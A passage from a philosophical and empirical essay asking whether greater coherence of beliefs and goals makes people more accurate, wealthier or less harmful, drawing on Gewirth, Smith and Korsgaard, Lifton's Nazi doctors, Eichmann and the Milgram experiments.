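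Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether people with more consistent beliefs also have more accurate ones by asking 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about prostate cancer screening. The participants estimated how common the cancer was, how often the PSA test gave the right result for people with and without it, and how likely a man who tested positive was to have it. The researchers then checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under the laws of probability, and how close they came to the scientific evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The economists' beliefs about the test's pros and cons also did not explain whether they said they had taken it.

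This is one small study, which asked highly educated people about a single subject. Gigerenzer also co-wrote the review that relies on it, so the two are not independent. Even so, the result fits the mathematics of incoherence. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is certain to be more accurate, but an incoherent person may still be more accurate than a coherent person with bad information.

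In one study the review mentions, more than 800 participants worked through 72 decision problems. Those who were inconsistent over time or violated the standard theory of choice under risk earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success in school. The study was unpublished when the review appeared. Its result also concerns only money earned in an experiment, and a participant who earned less may have got what she wanted if she preferred a smaller, safer payment.

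### Consistency and wealth

By contrast, a larger study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), found that people who chose more consistently in an experiment belonged to wealthier households. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

The participants came from a representative panel of over 2,000 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, they divided tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Each account was equally likely to be chosen, and the exchange rate between them varied. The researchers scored the choices with Afriat's efficiency index, on which 1 is perfect consistency. In the 2011 working paper, which covers 1,182 participants, the average score was 0.881, so on average they wasted as much as 12 percent of what they could have earned. People with low incomes wasted up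 to 3.3 percentage points more than people with high incomes, and older people up to 5.1 points more than the young.

To study wealth, Choi and colleagues used the score of the person most involved in each household's finances. In their main analysis of 566 households, which controlled for income, education, age and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 16 percent more wealth. If there were no real relationship, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Among people aged 35 or over, the difference was about 19 percent. Controlling for attitudes to risk and for conscientiousness changed the results little. People with higher scores were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law favours, so better financial decisions could explain part of the gap.

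The relationship is less obvious in a simple comparison. When the researchers split households at the median score and adjusted only for age, those above the median were just €4,260 wealthier on average, compared with mean household wealth of about €164,000. Chance could easily account for this difference. The main analysis also left out 74 households that owed more than they owned, because it used the logarithm of wealth. When the researchers analysed wealth in euros instead, for people aged 35 or over, the relationship was still large but the evidence for it was weaker.

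This correlation can't show that inconsistency makes people poor. Worrying about money could make someone choose less carefully in an experiment, or skill with numbers could improve both her choices and her savings. The panel had no measure of intelligence. But the result hardly changed when the researchers stopped adjusting for education, which counts against some unmeasured aspect of schooling as the explanation. It is also unclear whether the score reflects how people behave outside the experiment. In the 2025 Chinese study, Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between shoppers' consistency in a similar experiment and their consistency in the supermarket.

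The Dutch result is compatible with the failure to find people who had become money pumps, because it does not require that traders exploited the less consistent households. Whatever led them to divide their tokens inconsistently may also have led them to choose worse mortgages or put off saving. If so, training them to be consistent in the experiment would not necessarily make them richer.

### Conflicting goals and well-being

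Wealth is a poor measure of the harm inner conflict does. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray and colleagues found that people with more conflict among their goals tended to have lower well-being and more distress. This finding is closer to agency harm than anything in the literature on money pumps, because it concerns the goals people pursue in their own lives.

The direction of the effect is uncertain here too. A depressed person may rate her goals as more obstructive than she would if she felt better, since the usual grids rely on her own judgement of how much each goal hinders or helps the others. She may also have too little energy for all her goals, so that goals she could once have combined now compete. And because the amount of conflict people report depends partly on how many things they care about, they could reduce it by caring about less. The family doctor would have fewer conflicts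 if she stopped wanting to be home for supper. To find out whether conflict itself lowers well-being, researchers would have to help some people reconcile their goals without giving any up, and compare their well-being with that of people who had received some other kind of help.

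## Whether full consistency would rule out wrongdoing

The philosopher Greg Scherkoske raises a problem for anyone who defines integrity as coherence. If coherence helps people achieve whatever they are trying to achieve, it helps the vicious as much as the good, which makes it a morally dangerous trait. For example, a course that helped people reconcile their goals might make a swindler happier and his victims poorer. John Rawls had made a similar remark in *A Theory of Justice*. He wrote that people fall back on the virtues of integrity when they lose faith in long-established values, but that a tyrant might have those virtues to a high degree.

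Archer, who used the example of two country doctors to argue that integration helps people do what they judge right, accepts much of this. He thinks there could be a sincere, committed Nazi whose interests and moral views never clash. Since integration makes people act more reliably on their moral views, it would make this man worse. Archer therefore claims only that integration tends to improve people whose moral views are imperfect but reasonable.

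He also considers someone who ends the conflict between duty and self-interest by giving up on duty. He says a morally decent person will not contemplate doing this. That may be true when the choice is so stark, but the family doctor could gradually give up on duty by reading only the articles that play down the sleeping pill's dangers, and she would feel more at ease every month.

Some philosophers respond by building moral limits into the meaning of "integrity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes a car salesman who is wholeheartedly dedicated to getting the highest price and lies to customers whenever it helps. Few people would call him a man of integrity. Lynne McFall similarly thought that nobody could keep a straight face while praising Harold's integrity in "his single-minded pursuit of approval". They may be right about the word, but withholding it from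 the salesman doesn't make him less coherent or protect his customers. Cottingham thinks that Milton's Lucifer, who would rather reign in hell than serve in heaven, had an integrity that had degenerated into pride. In his view, we can say that integrity is not enough for a good life or reserve "true integrity" for lives directed at the good, and the moral conclusion is the same.

Scherkoske proposes a different account of integrity. According to a review of his book *Integrity and the Virtues of Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a person of integrity is faithful to the aim of having defensible convictions, and not simply to the convictions she happens to have. She takes challenges seriously, knows when to trust her own judgement and when to defer to others, and gives her reasons when asked. The committed Nazi lacks integrity on this account if he won't listen to objections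 or can't answer them. This makes integrity a better safeguard against wrongdoing, but it does so by requiring people to respond well to reasons, which is substantive rationality. The account leaves open whether coherence alone could stop anyone from aiming at harm.

### Coherent villains

David Hume thought that a fully consistent person could still do wrong. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He argued that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. A passion represents nothing. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, is just a state a person is in. A passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears something that doesn't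 exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who would let the world end to save his finger need not make either mistake. Hume could still call him wicked without accusing him of reasoning badly, because he thought that moral judgements come from feelings of approval and disapproval.

The standard tests of coherent preference support Hume. Suppose a perfectly benevolent woman satisfies all the usual axioms of rational choice, so that some utility function *u* describes her preferences and she always picks the option with the highest expected *u*. Suppose also that a man has the same beliefs and exactly the opposite preferences. If she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, he prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. His preferences contain no loops, because hers contain none. They also satisfy the usual axioms about gambles, so he always picks the option with the highest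 expected value of −*u*. A trader who can't turn her into a money pump can't do it to him either. The two are equally coherent by these tests, although he wants everyone to suffer as much as she wants them to flourish.

Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined a man like this in *Morality as consistency in living*, which discusses Korsgaard's lectures defending a Kantian view of morality. His ideally coherent Caligula aims to maximise the suffering of others. Unlike the Roman emperor, this Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or logic and has no sympathies that could conflict with his aim. If he is possible, anyone who condemns him must appeal to something besides consistency.

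Sharon Street defended the possibility of such agents in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, given the facts. A perfectly coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people, which many critics take as proof that her view is wrong. Street accepts this implication, but argues that it seems absurd largely because readers picture an ordinary cruel person, many of whose other attitudes would conflict with his cruelty. A Caligula with no such attitudes would be very unlike anyone we know. She adds that his victims, and everyone else, would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

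The title of her paper refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains Street's point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. On Monday he plans to make himself suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it. If he also remained indifferent throughout Tuesday, there would be no conflict. Coherence over time can therefore count against an odd aim that comes and goes, but Caligula's aim is steady. His example doesn't depend on his being human, so an artificial agent could have a harmful aim just as steadily.

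Caligula's coherence does not make torture permissible. Cottingham would say that he fails to respond to objective values, and Hume would call him vicious. Even if Street is right that Caligula has no reason to stop, other people can judge his actions by their own values. Anyone who wants to show that a perfectly coherent agent could not do wrong has to find a hidden inconsistency in Caligula.

### Gewirth's argument from action

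Alan Gewirth tried to do this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument consists of claims that any agent supposedly has to accept from the inside, so we can imagine Caligula working through it:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least to the extent of thinking it worth acting for.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
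4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right, and that I ought to respect it.

Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, physical safety and the other general conditions of successful action. If Gewirth's argument works, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone, because he denies his victim a right that he must claim for himself on grounds that apply equally to the victim.

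Gewirth's opening premises require only that an agent see some good in her purpose. The akratic doctor meets this requirement because she sees some good in getting the patient out of the door, even though she doesn't think it best to print the prescription.

The more serious dispute is over the move from needing something to having a right to it. Gewirth defends this move by arguing that if Caligula refused to claim a right to his freedom and well-being, he would have to accept that other people may take them away. Gewirth argues that Caligula can't consistently accept this while regarding freedom and well-being as things he must have.

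Bernard Williams replied that refusing to lay down one rule does not commit anyone to the opposite rule. Caligula can hire guards without saying that other people may attack him, or taking any view about what they are permitted to do. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but he doesn't think the householder has a duty to do so. MacIntyre objects that claims to rights make sense only where a society has suitable rules, whereas people need freedom and well-being in any society. Gewirth can answer that the burglar could do something other than burgle, while nobody can do anything at all without some freedom. This shows that the need for freedom is deeper than the burglar's need, but not that it gives anyone a right to freedom.

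If Caligula does claim the right, but says he has it only because he is emperor, Gewirth has a good answer. Caligula would have to accept that he would lose the right if someone deposed him. But after being deposed he would still be an agent with purposes, so by Gewirth's reasoning he would still have to claim the right. His rank therefore can't be what gives it to him.

It is less clear what Caligula commits himself to when he extends the right to others. Gewirth at first describes the claim as prudential, since it rests only on what Caligula needs for his own purposes. If the claim extends to everyone, each victim must also demand, for his own purposes, that Caligula leave him alone. Caligula can agree with this and keep harming them. Similarly, a chess player knows that her opponent needs his queen as much as she needs hers, but this gives her no reason to spare it.

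Gewirth therefore faces a dilemma. Caligula doesn't have to make a claim strong enough to bind other people, and he can grant everyone else the weaker claim that he does have to make without changing his behaviour. Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of objections to Gewirth's argument in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but most philosophers still don't accept it.

### Smith's ideal agent

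In a series of papers in the 2010s, Michael Smith argued from the function of an agent rather than from a claim to rights. He holds that "agent", like "toaster", names a kind of thing with a function, so some examples are better than others. An agent's function is to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in light of what it knows. An ideal agent has the full capacity to do both and fully exercises it.

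These capacities can conflict. Suppose a woman wants to believe that she will recover from an illness, whatever the evidence. Satisfying this desire would damage her ability to find out the truth. Smith infers that an ideal agent must also desire not to interfere with her own thinking. An ideal agent also depends on her past and future selves. Someone working through a long proof, for example, relies on having checked the early lines properly and on being able to finish the later ones. An ideal agent will therefore want to have working capacities in the future, and will not want to obstruct their use.

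Smith then argues that it would be arbitrary for her to care in this way only about herself, since she can depend on other agents too. He concludes that every ideal agent's two dominant desires are to help agents have the capacities they need and not to interfere with the use of those capacities. An ideal agent may also love football or Chopin, but she pursues them only as far as her dominant desires allow. On Smith's view, an ordinary person has reason to do exactly what her ideal counterpart would want her to do. Everyone, including Caligula, therefore has reason to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

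The doubtful step is from an agent's own future to other people. Caligula relies on himself to carry out on Tuesday what he planned on Monday, but he doesn't rely on his prisoners to think clearly or act freely, and his plans may require that they can't. Given his aim, it isn't arbitrary for him to distinguish between the agents he depends on and those he doesn't.

Smith might say that an ideal agent must be ready for any circumstances, including ones in which prisoners have power over their captors. But that would give Caligula only a prudent criminal's reason to choose his victims carefully. His cruelty need not interfere with his own thinking either, because he needs accurate beliefs to be cruel effectively. He could have all the desires that protect his own capacities without caring about anyone else's.

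### Korsgaard's tyrant

Korsgaard questions whether someone like Caligula is really unified. Plato's tyrant seems unified because one obsessive desire controls everything else in him. Korsgaard thinks this only resembles the unity of a just person, whose reason rules for the good of the whole person. The tyrant is ruled for the sake of his obsession, and he no longer asks whether its demands are worth meeting.

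This fits some obsessed people, but Gibbard's Caligula can reflect on his aim every morning and still endorse it. Korsgaard therefore needs to show that an immoral principle can't properly unify a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how her account of self-constitution is meant to show this. A principle such as "if you want to be rich, save" stops applying to people once they no longer want to be rich, so it can't bind them to a plan for the rest of their lives. For that they need a categorical principle, one that applies whatever they come to want. Korsgaard thinks such principles will also be moral, so anyone who is good at being a person will be a good person.

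But a principle can be categorical and still be appalling. Caligula might resolve to make others suffer even if he one day finds it tedious. R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements must apply to everyone alike, discussed a similar figure in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Hare expected most cruel people to give up their principles once they imagined being treated the same way. However, he admitted that a fanatical Nazi might apply his principle even to himself, and sincerely say that he should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

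Korsgaard also argues that people share reasons in something like the way they share a language. When someone calls out to you in a language you know, you can't hear the words as mere noise. Similarly, she argues, a torturer who understands his victim's plea to stop already hears it as a reason to stop. Caligula does understand the plea. He knows that the pain gives his victim a reason to want it to end, and that is why he chose the torture. But recognising that someone has a reason is different from sharing it. Like Gewirth and Smith, Korsgaard has trouble getting from what an agent must care about for his own sake to what he must care about for the sake of others.

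### Why be an agent?

Even if one of these arguments showed that Caligula fell short of a standard that comes with being an agent, he could still ask why he should care. Enoch published this "shmagency" objection in 2006. If being an agent requires respecting other people, Caligula can say he is content to be a shmagent, someone who makes and carries out plans without accepting that requirement. Similarly, a person who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anyone may not be playing chess, but it does not follow that she has any reason to start.

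Several philosophers have since defended Korsgaard's answer that choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it. A chess player with a hungry child can stop and consider, as a parent, whether to go on playing. But someone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is something agents do. David Velleman similarly argues that it makes no sense to ask whether to be an agent from outside agency, because there would be no reasons there to answer the question with.

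Enoch replied in 2011 that even if we can't stop being agents, meeting the standards of agency may not be worthwhile, and that agents themselves can question whether it is. Similarly, a conscript can doubt the value of a war while fighting in it.

This dispute partly depends on what "agency" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the issue depends on whether the kind of agency Korsgaard describes is inescapable for any rational, self-conscious being. Garnett's distinction between thin and thick unity can be applied to agency. In the thin sense, agency is choosing on some principle and acting on the choice. It is hard to see how anyone could avoid that, but Caligula does it very well. In a thicker sense, agency may include respect for other agents, but Caligula seems to manage without agency of that kind. To show that Caligula is inconsistent, an argument has to show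 that the same kind of agency is both unavoidable and incompatible with cruelty, and none of the arguments above clearly does so.

This does not prove that a coherent Caligula is possible. People can seem to imagine something that contains a hidden contradiction, such as a largest prime number. The example of the man with reversed preferences shows only that cruelty is compatible with the standard axioms of choice, and Gewirth, Smith and Korsgaard all think coherence requires more. But they have to identify the contradiction, as Euclid did for a largest prime.

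### Perfect coherence and more coherence

Even if Gewirth is right that no perfectly coherent agent could do wrong, it would not follow that making people more coherent makes them less harmful. Nobody is perfectly coherent, and a change that brings someone closer to perfect coherence may make him worse.

Suppose Victor collects debts for a moneylender. He visits 30 debtors a month and intends to threaten them all, but 10 have small children. He pities these 10, leaves without threatening them, and is then angry with himself for being soft. He also claims a right not to be beaten up but denies that debtors have one. If Gewirth is correct, this is a contradiction, though Victor has never noticed it.

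| | Remaining inconsistencies | Debtors threatened each month |
|---|---|---|
| Victor now | His pity conflicts with his job, and he denies debtors a right he claims for himself | 20 |
| After he hardens himself | He denies debtors a right he claims for himself | 30 |
| If he became perfectly coherent | None | 0 |

By hardening himself, Victor removes one inconsistency and adds none, so he becomes less fragmented. He also threatens 10 more people every month. He would stop making threats only if he resolved the contradiction about rights, and he may now be less likely to notice it, since his pity might have led him to think about what debtors are entitled to.

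Economists call a similar problem the theory of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If an economy can't satisfy one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, satisfying more of the others may make things worse. Similarly, the rain agent could have become coherent in a way that made her beliefs much less accurate on a dry day.

Victor could have resolved the conflict between his pity and his job by finding other work, which would have made him both more coherent and less harmful. But he could also have become more coherent by suppressing his pity, so the result depends on whether the job or the pity is easier for him to give up. His wages depend on threatening people, while he loses nothing by suppressing his pity. Archer therefore has to limit his claim to morally decent people. He predicts that when they reconcile their duties with their interests,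 they will usually adjust their interests. Lydgate, for example, would have bought cheaper furniture if he had been more integrated.

Archer's prediction could be correct even if Gewirth is wrong. A perfectly coherent Caligula might exist, while most people would still treat others better if their goals fitted together. Philosophers can try to settle by argument whether perfect coherence excludes wrongdoing, but finding out whether greater coherence makes people less harmful requires observing how many real people harden themselves, as Victor did, and how many look for other work.

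## Divided and single-minded perpetrators

Some researchers who study mass murder think killers often still have feelings like the pity of Victor, the imaginary debt collector. On this view, the feelings don't restrain the killers because they keep them separate from their work. Other researchers argue that the worst perpetrators had few such feelings to keep separate, because they believed in what they were doing.

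### The doctors at Auschwitz

In 1977 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began studying doctors who had served the Nazi regime. *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (Lifton, 1982) reports on his interviews with 28 of them. Only five had worked in concentration camps. Six had been involved in killing psychiatric patients, which the regime called euthanasia, and most of the rest were medical officials or racial theorists. Lifton also interviewed 80 Auschwitz survivors who had done medical work there, most of whom were doctors.

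At Auschwitz, SS doctors met the trains and carried out "selections". Without examining anyone, they sent most of the arriving Jews to the gas chambers and kept some fit young adults alive to work. The doctor on duty then rode to a gas chamber, usually in a vehicle marked with a red cross, to supervise the killing. Yet some of these men were affectionate at home and considerate to particular prisoners.

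In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), Lifton explains this by "doubling", in which a person forms a second self that is fairly independent of the first. The "Auschwitz self" carried out the selections and felt little about them, while the older self went on being a husband, a father and a healer. Lifton distinguishes doubling from multiple personality, in which the selves often don't know about each other. A Nazi doctor knew that he selected people but did not interpret the selections as murder. He also differs from David Lewis, who corrected his beliefs about Princeton as soon as he compared them, because reminding the doctor of what he had done would have told him nothing new.

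In one respect such a doctor was less inconsistent than he seems. If he didn't regard selections as murder, they didn't conflict with a belief that murder is wrong. Ella Lingens-Reiner, a prisoner doctor, pointed to the chimneys and asked an SS doctor how he could reconcile them with his Hippocratic oath. He answered that a doctor who finds a gangrenous appendix must remove it, and he thought of the Jews as a gangrenous appendix in the German people.

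Lifton believes that few SS doctors held such an extreme view. Most accepted only fragments of Nazi ideology, such as the idea that Germany had a "Jewish problem" that needed a solution. But he also describes ideology as a bridge between the two selves, because the hope of reviving Germany appealed to both the family man and the camp doctor. Beliefs that the two selves shared therefore explain some of the behavior that Lifton attributes to their division, or "doubling".

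Two of Lifton's cases show how the camp dealt with reluctant doctors. "Dr A" was appalled when he arrived and wanted to leave, but stayed after a superior assured him that he would not have to do selections. When the chief camp doctor later ordered him to do them, he went to Berlin and said he was psychologically incapable of it, and a senior officer excused him. The younger "Dr B" took his place and almost collapsed at the first selection he saw. The camp let his wife live with him and put him under the guidance of Josef Mengele, a committed Nazi, who taught him that selections saved lives. It also assigned a Jewish prisoner, a distinguished professor, to help him finish his medical thesis, and Dr B grew close to him. After several weeks Dr B could do selections. He did them until the end of the war, and killed himself in American custody.

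This fits doubling well, although Lifton heard it from Dr A, who felt guilty about the man who had replaced him. Both doctors were horrified at first. They may have differed less in the structure of their minds than in whether a superior excused them.

About 70 percent of the doctors Lifton approached agreed to talk, a few of them for 30 hours or more, and he checked much of what they told him against records and other people's accounts. He noticed that none of them really faced what they had done, and that many described their past as if they had watched it. This could be a trace of doubling, but it is also a convenient way for an old man to talk about his crime. People who saw what a doctor did on the ramp couldn't tell Lifton whether a second self had done it.

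The theory is also hard to test because Lifton applies it so widely. In *The Psychology of Genocide*, a part of his book, he claims that every Nazi doctor at Auschwitz doubled, including one who avoided selections, and he found considerable doubling in people of very different characters. He says the doctor who avoided selections limited his doubling, but he had no measure of doubling independent of what the doctor did. Without one, doubling can't explain why some doctors killed and others refused.

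### Killers in compartments

In *The Killing Compartments: The Mentality of Mass Murder* (2015), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan extends the idea from minds to societies. In his account, a regime teaches people to see a group as an enemy, separates that group from everyone else, and sets aside places and times for killing. A man can kill inside such a compartment and return to ordinary life, keeping the part of him that kills separate from what he considers his real self.

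De Swaan rejects the common view that almost anyone would do what the perpetrators did in the same situation. He compares the path to a killing site to a vibrating sieve that gradually selects people who are only slightly more disposed to violence than others. If he is right, part of the apparent effect of a compartment comes from who ends up in it.

Most of de Swaan's evidence comes from trials, where defendants have every reason to present themselves as ordinary men who had no choice. In Harvard Gazette's *Evil in the making*, he says that perpetrators seem to have a remarkably low sense of agency, as if events had simply happened to them, but that this may be an artefact of testifying before judges. He also notes that killers on the winning side rarely appear in court at all. Interviews outside court may have the same problem. Caspar (2024), in *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide*,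 analyses interviews with former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia, many of whom said that they had simply followed orders. Their accounts could be similar because their actions had a common cause, or because they were giving the same excuse.

Some of de Swaan's examples suggest narrow sympathy rather than a divided mind. He describes a judge who asked a defendant whether he felt pity for the people he had killed. The man said yes, it had been awful, and complained about the blood on his uniform and the shrieking of the women. De Swaan thinks many perpetrators have a working conscience that covers only their families, superiors and comrades. Someone like that doesn't have to wall off sympathy for his victims, because he has none. He can love his family and kill strangers without inconsistency, since he never thought strangers mattered.

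### Eichmann before and after his capture

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he presented himself as a minor official who had obeyed orders. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, did not accept this, but she concluded that he was thoughtless. She called what she had seen "the banality of evil".

The historian Bettina Stangneth challenged Arendt's picture of Eichmann in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, which draws on papers from his years in Argentina, including interviews he gave in 1957 to Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi and journalist. Roger Berkowitz, who reviewed the book for The American Interest (2014), considers Eichmann's last long speech to Sassen the best evidence of his convictions. Eichmann calls himself a cautious bureaucrat but says that "a fanatical warrior" accompanied the bureaucrat.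 He regrets nothing, and says he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews in one of their own counts. Elsewhere he blames himself for helping to leave the killing unfinished.

On this evidence, the bureaucrat and the warrior were two roles with one purpose, not two selves in Lifton's sense. Stangneth thinks Eichmann spoke from a complete system of thought, in which races fought until only one was left. Haslam, Reicher and Birney add in *Questioning authority* that Eichmann challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary. An official who cared only about obeying would have waited for instructions.

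Eichmann reported feeling horror at the killing. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013), he remembers a mass shooting at which a woman held up her child, and says he wanted to tell the men not to shoot. He also says that when he first saw a gas van, his knees buckled and he refused to look inside. Afterwards he complained to his superior about the methods, saying that such shootings would turn German men into sadists. By his own account, his horror made him want a different way of killing but did not make him doubt the aim.

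Eichmann had an audience in Argentina too. According to Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil*, Stangneth herself writes that he reinvented himself "for each new audience and every new alarm". Old Nazis might have enjoyed hearing from a fanatical warrior, just as judges might have been more lenient with a clerk. But he was not simply telling Sassen and his publisher what they wanted to hear, because they hoped he would help them deny the Holocaust, and he confirmed it and boasted of his part in it. His exact words are less certain, because Sassen prepared the extracts that *Life* magazine published in 1960. In that version, Eichmann adds that he did not mean wiping the Jews out entirely.

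Arendt had read those extracts, and Berkowitz argues that her critics misunderstand her. By thoughtlessness she meant that Eichmann was almost incapable of seeing anything from another person's point of view. For example, he told the court that he and the Jews of Vienna had worked together on their emigration, when in fact he had been stripping them of their property. Arendt had also argued, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, that ideologues value logical consistency above everything, even the content of the idea they start from. Having called a race unfit to live, they conclude that they must exterminate it. On Berkowitz's reading, Eichmann was dangerous because he held to a coherent view of the world and never let anyone else's experience disturb it.

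This does not vindicate everything Arendt wrote. Berkowitz concedes that she was probably wrong to doubt that Eichmann ever believed in Nazism. David Luban quotes a passage in which she describes evil deeds that could not be traced to any wickedness, pathology or "ideological conviction" in the person who did them. Stangneth's evidence counts heavily against that description of Eichmann. It does not refute the point about other people's perspectives, since a man can think hard about race for years without ever imagining what it is like to be deported.

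### Milgram's volunteers

People came to apply Arendt's phrase to the experiments Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. A volunteer, the "teacher", gave what he thought were increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner" after each mistake the learner made. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks. In the standard version, 65 percent of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram thought they had submitted to authority and stopped attending to what they were doing.

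Haslam and colleagues point out that if the volunteers were following orders, clearer orders should have worked better. The experimenter had four set phrases for people who hesitated, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no choice, you must continue". The more a phrase resembled an order, the less often people complied. This comparison is not quite fair, because only people who had resisted the first three phrases heard the fourth. Haslam, Reicher and Birney therefore ran an experiment in which different people heard different phrases. Participants had a much milder task, choosing insulting words for increasingly pleasant groups of people. The most effective phrase was "The experiment requires that you continue", which appeals to a shared project.

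Their explanation, which they call "engaged followership", is that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought his research worthwhile. This would explain why fewer people continued to the end when the experimenter left the room or the learner was a friend.

Support also comes from cards in Milgram's archive at Yale, which, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, contained participants' transcribed responses. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, found that participants' pleasure at having taken part stood out in these responses. They attribute this to the experimenter's success in convincing participants that they were contributing to progress.

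But these people were looking back after Milgram had told them the real purpose of the research, when they had a strong motive to think that the science was important. The Psychologist reports that Hollander and Turowetz looked instead at interviews from immediately after the sessions, and concluded that engaged followership was too simple an explanation. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accept that relatively few people in these interviews mentioned commitment to the experimenter's goals. Participants said they had trusted him not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher think this extends their theory, since people trust those they identify with. But a volunteer who believed that the learner was safe need not have been divided, or have thought that science justified torture. Gibson, in *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities*, warns more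 generally against treating Milgram's papers as the unvarnished truth.

Even those who continued were often visibly torn between the learner's cries and the experimenter's requests. The experiment therefore involved both commitment to a cause and inner conflict, probably in the same people. In the standard version, 35 percent of the volunteers resolved the conflict by refusing to continue.

### Conviction and imbalance

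Milgram's volunteers had known about their cause for less than an hour, whereas the American psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral convictions that people already have. She distinguishes these from merely strong opinions, since someone can feel strongly about a football team without thinking its rivals are wicked.

In experiments that Skitka and Houston published in 2001, participants read about a man accused of murder who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante before trial. Participants thought the outcome was fairer after a trial when the story left his guilt uncertain, but about equally fair either way when the story made his guilt clear. Being sure that he deserved to die seems to have made people care less about whether he was tried first.

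Because Skitka and Houston varied the stories, they could be fairly confident about what caused the difference. But accepting a vigilante's act in a story is very different from becoming a vigilante. How dangerous a moral conviction is also depends heavily on its content, and some convictions can protect people from bad influences. In a later study by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), people with stronger moral objections to torture were less likely to give way to a group that favoured it.

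In *On the Psychology of Extremism*, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2021) offer a more general theory. They argue that most people are moderate because their needs restrain one another, and that extremism becomes possible when this inner conflict is lost. A young man may want glory, but he also wants to stay alive, keep his friends and see his mother. If his need for glory becomes strong enough to suppress the others, he will consider methods he would otherwise have ruled out.

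The paper presents a theory and reviews earlier research, and much of the evidence for suppression comes from small laboratory effects. In experiments by Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), for example, people were slower to recognise words for their other goals after being reminded of a goal they were committed to. This shows that one goal can briefly suppress others, but it doesn't show that the same process turns people into terrorists, and testing that in an experiment would be unethical.

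Kruglanski and colleagues also apply the theory to extreme athletes and to people who sacrifice everything to help others, so an overriding need makes someone extreme without determining whether he will be cruel. Having such a need is also different from what Cottingham meant by integration. A man who has stopped thinking about his mother has not found a place for her in his life, and his love for her may return once the need for glory fades.

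### People who do unusual good

If division enabled evil and unity enabled good, exceptionally good people should be exceptionally unified. Archer used the study of 25 award-winning volunteers to support a similar claim. Frimer and colleagues (2011) had matched the Canadian winners with 25 people of similar backgrounds. They interviewed everyone about their lives, asked them to list their personal goals, and had coders look for signs of self-advancement, such as ambition and influence, and of concern for others. The winners showed more of both and connected the two more often. Showing more of both could have produced more connections by chance, but the researchers found that this did not explain the result.

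Anne Colby and William Damon's *Some Do Care* (1992) reached a similar conclusion from long interviews with 23 Americans who had devoted themselves to moral causes. These people regarded their personal and moral goals as the same and pursued them together. But Colby and Damon had no comparison group. One of their criteria for choosing participants was also that a person's actions should match her principles, so the study was unlikely to find hypocrisy.

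Neither study included anyone notably bad. Frimer and colleagues (2012) included such people in a follow-up, which drew its subjects from *Time* magazine's lists of influential people. Social scientists rated these figures morally, and the researchers compared the highest-rated with the lowest-rated, who included some tyrants. Coders analysed their speeches and interviews, noting what each person wanted and for what purpose. The highest-rated figures treated power and achievement as means of helping other people, while the lowest-rated treated them as means to more power and achievement.

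The study counts the tyrants as less integrated only because it defines integration as joining self-advancement to concern for others. Wanting power in order to get more power involves no conflict. The tyrants' goals were consistent with one another but served a different end, much like those of Cottingham's politician who loved only money and power. Speeches are poor evidence of what anyone wants, since dictators often claim to be serving their people. But such claims would have made the tyrants look more like the admired figures, so they can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

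### One aim and many offices

Historians have had a similar argument about the Nazi state. "Intentionalists", such as Lucy Dawidowicz, explained the Holocaust mainly by Hitler's intentions. They argued that he had wanted to destroy the Jews since long before he took power, and that his government carried out his programme once the war made this possible.

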